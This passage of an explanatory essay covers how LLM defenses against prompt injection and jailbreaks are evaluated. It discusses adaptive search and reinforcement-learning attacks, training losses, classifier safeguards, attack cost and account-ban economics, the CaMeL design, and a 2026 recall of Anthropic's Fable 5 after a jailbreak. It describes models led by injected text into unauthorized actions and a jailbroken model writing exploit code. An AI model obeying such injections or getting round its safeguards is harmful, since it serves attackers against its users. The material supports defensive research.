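Some of the researchers who built StruQ and MetaSecAlign have accepted the result and tried to fix the weakness, including David Wagner, who broke image defenses with Carlini between 2016 and 2018. In *SecOPD* (2026), Peng, Lian and colleagues write that static tests had overstated MetaSecAlign's robustness. Their new training method scores each word of a reply separately, so a reply that serves both the user and the attacker gets credit only for the part that serves the user. They tested it with *PISmith* (2026), a reinforcement-learning attack that had already beaten a small version of MetaSecAlign. The attack succeeded 94.0% of the time against MetaSecAlign and 9.0% of the time against the new model.

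That improvement depended heavily on the choice of attack. Two months later, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, ran the retest's search method against the same defense and succeeded 86.7% of the time. The search had 800 attempts per example and PISmith had ten, which may explain part of the gap. Either way, a reader who saw only the 9.0% would have been badly misled, even though that evaluation was adaptive.

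Chen and colleagues, who include the researcher who built the retest's search attack, give two reasons for MetaSecAlign's failure. One is that it trained on weak, fixed injections. The other is in its training loss:

$$\text{loss}=-\log\sigma\big(0.1\,[\,m_{\text{new}}(x_{\text{inj}})-m_{\text{orig}}(x)\,]\big),\qquad m(x)=\log\frac{P(\text{reply obeying the user}\mid x)}{P(\text{reply obeying the attacker}\mid x)}$$

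Here $m$ measures how strongly a model prefers the reply that obeys the user, for the model in training ("new") and for the original undefended model ("orig"). The input $x_{\text{inj}}$ contains an injection, 0.1 is a fixed scaling constant, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. The loss compares the new model's preference with the original model's. In MetaSecAlign, $x$ is the injected input, so the comparison is with a model that the injection has already fooled. SecPO changes $x$ to the same input without the injection.

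Suppose the original model is $e^{20}$ times as likely to give the attacker's reply as the user's when the injection is in its input, and $e^{20}$ times as likely to give the user's reply when it isn't. Suppose also that a half-trained model is equally likely to give either reply. MetaSecAlign's loss is then $-\log\sigma(2)$, or 0.13, so further training changes the model little. SecPO's loss is $-\log\sigma(-2)$, or 2.13, so training continues to shift the model toward the user's reply.

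Chen and colleagues also ran an attack during training, making 240 attempts to find a strong injection for each example. They then reused those injections to train a larger model. On a test of instruction following, the search attack succeeded 93.7% of the time against MetaSecAlign, 60.9% with the stronger training examples alone, and 13.3% with the new loss function as well. On the retest's 80 AgentDojo scenarios, the attack's success rate fell from 78.8% to 8.8%, and the model's ordinary abilities did not noticeably decline.

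Training against strong attacks helped here too, which is the best evidence so far that the lesson from image classifiers carries over to language models. But the evidence comes from the defense's own developers, who say stronger attacks may defeat it. Most of the successful attacks they examined presented an unauthorized action as a necessary step in the user's task, which is also how people get deceived.

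### What an attack costs

A success rate doesn't measure how much effort the attacker needed. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) borrow the idea of a work factor, the computation needed to break a system, from classical security. They plot the share of successful jailbreaks against the computation spent, and argue that a defense can protect a system by making attacks require more computation, as well as by making them fail.

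In Ehghaghi and colleagues' tests on one family of models, increasing model size from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters raised the computation a gradient attack needed for 50% success about twentyfold. For a much simpler attack, which wraps requests in ready-made templates, the computation rose only 2.8-fold. An attacker can choose the template attack, so the twentyfold increase offers little protection. They did not test adaptive attacks, which could reduce the required computation further.

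Chen and colleagues found that their training raised the mean cost of a successful AgentDojo attack from $5.92 to $34.90. These averages exclude money spent on scenarios the attacker never broke, more than nine in ten for the new model, so the real cost per success is higher. But an attacker who can reuse the same text against a thousand victims pays about 3.5 cents for each.

Another option is to report how many attempts an attacker needs to reach a chosen success rate, as *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) proposes. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker needs about 230 attempts for a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. If the chance per attempt is 0.1%, the attacker needs about 2,300. A test that stopped after ten attempts would report success rates of about 10% and 1%, so both defenses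 might look fairly safe.

### What a convincing evaluation contains

Nasr and colleagues draw four lessons: small static tests are misleading, automatic attacks are useful but not sufficient, people still find attacks that automatic methods miss, and models that judge other models' replies are unreliable. Later work helps turn these lessons into requirements.

An evaluation must use an adaptive attack, and it should show that the attack is strong enough to break an undefended model. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that six adaptive attacks succeeded against MetaSecAlign only 5% to 12.5% of the time on average, far below the retest's 96%. The models were smaller, but the same attacks succeeded against the undefended versions only about 14% and 32% of the time, so they were too weak to be a good test of any defense.

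An attack may also fail for technical reasons. *RAISED* (2026) tested its own defense with PISmith, but in most setups the attacker kept scoring zero and so had nothing to learn from. The paper concludes that a failed run "is not evidence of adaptive robustness" and claims protection only against static attacks.

Researchers need to define a successful attack in a way that the attacker can't satisfy by accident. In the retest, the reinforcement-learning attacker learned to raise its score against StruQ by repeating a phrase many times, so the higher score wasn't evidence about the defense. Chen and colleagues checked 1,024 replies by hand and found that a common test, which looks for a telltale word, wrongly counted 67 as successful attacks. Requiring nine verdicts from three judge models to agree produced no errors on the same replies.

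The results should include the attacker's budget and the defense's effect on ordinary work. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) gives competing attacks the same number of queries, because a comparison at different budgets means little. For systems that restrict an agent's actions, *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes also counting how often the system stops to ask the user for approval.

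Finally, outsiders should be able to attack the defense themselves. Nasr and colleagues ask developers to release code that people can easily query, and to spend time trying to break their own work by hand. Cost is less of an obstacle now that Chen and colleagues have released a version of the search attack that runs on all 80 scenarios for under $200. AI agents can now devise new attack methods, and *Claudini* (2026) argues that such automated research should be the minimum standard for evaluating a defense.

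Even an evaluation that does all this can't prove a defense sound. It can only show that researchers tried hard to break the defense and failed. In 2024, Carlini had doubted that anyone could tell whether a language-model defense worked. The retest resolves only part of that doubt, because it shows how to find out that a defense fails but not how to confirm that one works.

The Google DeepMind paper *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that by fall 2026, injections from a large public contest succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models. The researchers then had groups of AI agents search for injections that would make a model take an irrelevant but usually harmless action. In the main comparison, Gemini 4 Argon resisted every attack by three weaker Gemini models within 150 queries, so a test using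 only those attackers would have given it a perfect score. When Argon was both attacker and target, it resisted in 87% of scenarios within 150 queries and 66% within the full budget of 320. These figures are for the model alone, with the product's outside defenses switched off.

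## Relying on safeguards: the Fable 5 dispute of 2026

In late 2025, Carlini wrote in *Are large language models worth it?*, an essay based on a talk to language-model researchers, that he was himself thinking a lot about how to reduce the risk of jailbreaks. He worried that a jailbroken model might help someone make a biological weapon, if models ever became capable of that. He disclosed that he works for Anthropic and would gain financially if language models succeed, and said his opinions are not necessarily the company's. Likewise, Anthropic's positions in the 2026 dispute are not evidence of what Carlini thinks.

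In the essay he wrote that he would never restrict hammers or debuggers, but that nobody should be free to enrich uranium in a garage. Language models still felt like tools to him, though he did not rule out that some might become as harmful as weapons. The dispute was about a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release publicly without special safeguards.

### Screening prompts and replies

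The main safeguard was a set of filters developed from the work of Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) in *Constitutional Classifiers*. Their method starts with a "constitution", a plain-language list of rules about what is allowed and what isn't. For example, the rules allow explaining high-school chemistry but not helping someone acquire restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training writes sample requests and replies for each rule. The researchers then translate and reword the samples, combine them with known jailbreak techniques, and train two classifiers on the results.

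One classifier reads the prompt. The other reads the reply as the model writes it, and after each token estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system cuts the reply off. The main part of the output classifier's training loss is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} -\log p(\text{correct label of the whole reply} \mid \text{first } t \text{ tokens})$$

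where $T$ is the length of the reply. Suppose a reply turns out to be harmful. A classifier that gave this a probability of 0.2 after ten tokens adds 1.61 to the loss at that point, and one that gave it 0.9 adds only 0.11. Training therefore favors classifiers that recognize a harmful reply early.

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a method that would get answers to ten forbidden questions about weapons. In an estimated 3,000 or more hours of attempts, nobody got all ten answers at even half the detail an unprotected model would give, and nobody got more than six at similar detail. The researchers traced one apparent success to a software error that let through up to 128 tokens after the filter had triggered.

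The prototype also refused too many ordinary requests, so the team trained a lighter version. In automated tests, the system using it refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts kept out of its training, compared with 14% without the classifiers. It refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The human red-teamers therefore tested a different system from the one with few extra refusals and a low added running cost. The automated result is weaker evidence because those attacks did not adapt to the defense.

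A successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, appeared in January 2026. Its classifiers judge the prompt and reply together. A first check that uses little compute passes only suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. The paper also tests linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of the protected model's internal activations. The probes need very little extra compute because the model has already produced the activations. The best probe was nearly as robust as the small separate classifiers, and combining the two kinds improved robustness while using less compute. The saving matters because a classifier about as capable as the model it protects could double the cost of each query, as *AI Safety at the Frontier* notes.

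### Why developers distinguish universal from narrow jailbreaks

Sharma and colleagues call a jailbreak universal if it reliably gets detailed answers to the vast majority of harmful questions in one field, such as chemical weapons. A narrow jailbreak unlocks little beyond one specific behavior. Making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice can't tell a correct answer from a wrong one. If a jailbreak gave a correct answer 60% of the time at each of ten steps, the novice would get all ten right only about 0.6% of the time.

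The distinction gives developers an easier goal than stopping every jailbreak, and a way to decide which reports are urgent. But the argument is weaker for hacking, because an attacker can run an exploit and see whether it works. Carlini's essay describes a benchmark of about a thousand programs with known flaws, on which a model scored 66% when allowed thirty attempts. He considers that a fair measure because a real attacker could also keep trying and discard the failures. A narrow jailbreak that yields a single working exploit may do serious damage.

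### Three days from launch to recall

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, along with Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted. Mythos 5 went only to selected organizations that defend software and infrastructure. When Fable 5's classifiers detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Anthropic also began keeping business customers' data for 30 days to investigate attacks.

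When Fable 5 launched, one outside partner had found that it complied with no harmful single-message cyber requests, even with 30 public jailbreak techniques, but this was a static evaluation. People who were offered rewards had spent over 1,000 hours searching for a universal jailbreak without finding one, but the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had made progress towards one in a brief session. Anthropic said that preventing universal jailbreaks completely was probably impossible.

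That week, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then raised the matter with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on June 11.

At 1:15 p.m. the next day, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw its most advanced models. At 5:21 p.m. the company received an export-control directive barring all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

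### The case for the recall and the case against

Most officials who gave reasons did so anonymously. One told Axios, in *They screwed us* (2026), that Anthropic had known a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. Others said the company had failed to honor a recent executive order on cybersecurity. A source familiar with the administration's thinking said Anthropic had at first refused to treat Amazon's report as a real problem, which a source close to Anthropic denied. The White House was already concerned that Anthropic had given an organization with ties to the Chinese Communist Party access to its earlier Mythos model. Anthropic later revoked that access.

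In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic replied that perfect jailbreak resistance is probably not possible for any developer today. It had aimed to make universal jailbreaks expensive, keep other jailbreaks narrow, and catch successful attacks through monitoring. The company argued that if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, nobody could release a new frontier model. It accepted that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. It also said the directive gave no specific details of the security concern.

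Both sides agreed that Fable 5 could be jailbroken, since Anthropic had said so at launch. They disagreed about how much harm a jailbreak had to enable before the government should act. Anthropic has the better evidence on what Amazon's researchers obtained. It reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of them, and all eight models Anthropic tried could do the same, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. Cybersecurity experts made a similar point in an open letter. Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic crisis talks with Commerce over Fable 5 ban* that more than 100 experts protested.

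But these comparisons cover only what the researchers got from the model, and a determined attacker might have developed the method further. Anthropic's description of the bypass as minor is also debatable. Anthropic says the method unlocked only requests in a "safety margin", which are probably harmless and blocked as a precaution, but its later list of what the classifiers should stop classes exploit development as high-risk. The exploit gave attackers little new because weaker models could write the same code, but the safeguard still missed something it was supposed to block.

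### The terms of the return

Officials told Axios that the Commerce Department would meet Logan Graham, Dave Orr and Carlini, three senior Anthropic staff, on Monday, June 15. The report describes a planned meeting, so it doesn't show whether Carlini attended or what he argued.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that it said blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. A US official told Axios (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026) that the National Security Agency and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, had found the first changes inadequate and prompted further fixes. Anthropic wrote that the Center's researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong." Both accounts may be true, because a defense can be much stronger than other defenses and still fail a particular test.

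The 99% figure is for one known technique, so it is weak evidence about attackers who change the technique in response. The new classifier also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in exchange to search for and fix security problems, tell the government about malicious use, and help write standards for later models. Anthropic also promised officials early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, prompt notice of significant jailbreaks, and computing power for government tests.

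Anthropic then published a draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks from 0 to 4, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The rating depends on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily attackers can find it. A jailbreak that takes an attacker no further than existing tools rates 0 overall, regardless of the other factors. Anthropic's example is a jailbreak that reveals Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw. It would have been severe in December 2021, before other tools could find the flaw, but would rate 0 today because every scanner detects it.

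A scale like this would have given the two sides something specific to argue about in June. But the rating depends heavily on the choice of comparison models, and developers have an interest in a low rating, so outsiders would need to be able to repeat the comparison.

### Later tests of Fable models

In July, FAR.AI compared four companies' models in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It split public jailbreaks into components, recombined them automatically and counted a combination as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. It cost $58 to break xAI's Grok 4.5 in every field tested, and under $300 to break Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

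The comparison shows large differences between companies, but The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* explains that FAR.AI deliberately left out adaptive attacks, so the $14,000 does not estimate what a skilled attacker would spend. According to the same interview notes, a determined expert would need weeks to break Anthropic's or OpenAI's defenses.

Franco (2026) did use adaptive attacks in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*. An attacker model pursued 7,826 harmful goals, ranging from insults and misinformation to malware, and an attack counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models rated the reply harmful.

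| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed disguises, such as encodings and role-play templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not run |
| One persuasive rewording, without feedback | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Adaptive search, rewriting prompts after each reply | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

Adaptive search succeeded against Fable 5 more than a hundred times as often as fixed disguises did, so a static evaluation alone would have made the model look almost unbreakable. Fable 5 resisted adaptive search better than Opus 4.8 mostly because it answered less often. It replied to 56% of attempts, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8. The search succeeded at nearly the same rate on the prompts each model answered.

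Fable 5.1 did worse than its predecessor, perhaps partly because it faced a newer attacker model. Each success in Franco's test was a single harmful reply, so none was a universal jailbreak. Neither Franco nor FAR.AI searched adaptively for a universal jailbreak, which is the test that matters most for Anthropic's safety argument. Neither tested Fable 5.2, the version Anthropic now sells.

### Making attacks expensive

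Anthropic accepts that some attacks will succeed and tries to make them slow, costly and easy to notice. Davies reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that testers had broken every system they tried, but that the time needed to break some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months.

Extra layers help most when they fail on different inputs. If three filters each miss one attack in ten, independently of each other, one attack in a thousand gets past all three. If they all miss the same attacks, one in ten still gets through. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI makes this objection to linear probes in the Cognitive Revolution interview. The probes read the same internal activations that produce the model's reply, so an attack that misleads the model may mislead the probe too.

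Monitoring also raises an attacker's costs if it leads to account bans. Suppose an attack takes 200 suspicious attempts and the company bans an account after 20. The attacker needs ten accounts, which is no obstacle if each costs $5. Gleave considers bans weak because resellers sell new accounts cheaply. He suggests requiring a minimum deposit. At $100 per account, the same attack would tie up $1,000.

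Another way to make jailbreaks harder is to widen the safety margin, but this inconveniences ordinary users. Gleave once asked Fable 5 how sake is fermented, and the system treated this as a biology question and passed it to Opus. He thinks wide margins can work for biology but not for software, because writing a rootkit, a program that hides an intruder's presence, is similar to writing an ordinary driver.

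Even so, Gleave is more optimistic than when he questioned Carlini in Vienna. For a decade he mostly thought the problem was unsolvable, but he now believes defenders have the advantage against people seeking detailed help with harmful projects. An attacker has to keep the model complying over thousands of tokens without triggering any monitor, which is much harder than making a classifier mislabel one image. He is less hopeful about requests with both harmful and legitimate uses, the kind that caused the Fable 5 dispute.

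### Limiting what a deceived model can do

Carlini also helped Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues develop CaMeL, a defense that assumes the attacker will fool the model. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) introduced CaMeL, which extends the two-model arrangement that Carlini described at Harvard.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob the report he requested at the last meeting, and the meeting notes contain Bob's address and the report's name. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program that opens the notes, extracts the address and the name, fetches the report and sends it. A second model, which has no tools, reads the notes and supplies those two values. An instruction hidden in the notes can't add a step to the program, because the model that writes the program never receives the instruction.

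The hidden instruction might still cause the second model to supply the attacker's address instead of Bob's. CaMeL therefore runs the program in an interpreter that labels each value with its origin and who may see it. Before each action, ordinary code checks the labels against a policy. If the policy allows a confidential report to be sent only to people who already have access to it, the interpreter blocks the message or prompts the user to approve it.

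On AgentDojo, the benchmark used in the 2025 retest, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with these protections enabled, compared with 84% for an undefended system. Trying 800 wordings helps an attacker much less against CaMeL than against a filter, because no wording changes the policy check.

CaMeL's protection depends on how good its policies are, and someone has to write them. If the system asks for approval too often, users may start approving everything. CaMeL also can't safely carry out a request such as "do whatever this email asks", where the untrusted text has to determine the plan. Hidden text can still make the second model return a false summary. A program can also leak a secret indirectly, for example if the number of times it loads a web page depends on a private value.

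CaMeL would not have prevented the Fable 5 dispute, because it treats the user's request as trustworthy and in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. The closest equivalent to CaMeL for jailbreaks is to leave dangerous material out of a model's training data, so that a jailbroken model has less of it to reveal. Gleave favors this approach, but it suits biology better than software, where finding a flaw takes the same skill whether the user wants to fix it or exploit it. Anthropic limits who can use those software abilities, and offers Mythos 5 only to organizations it has approved.
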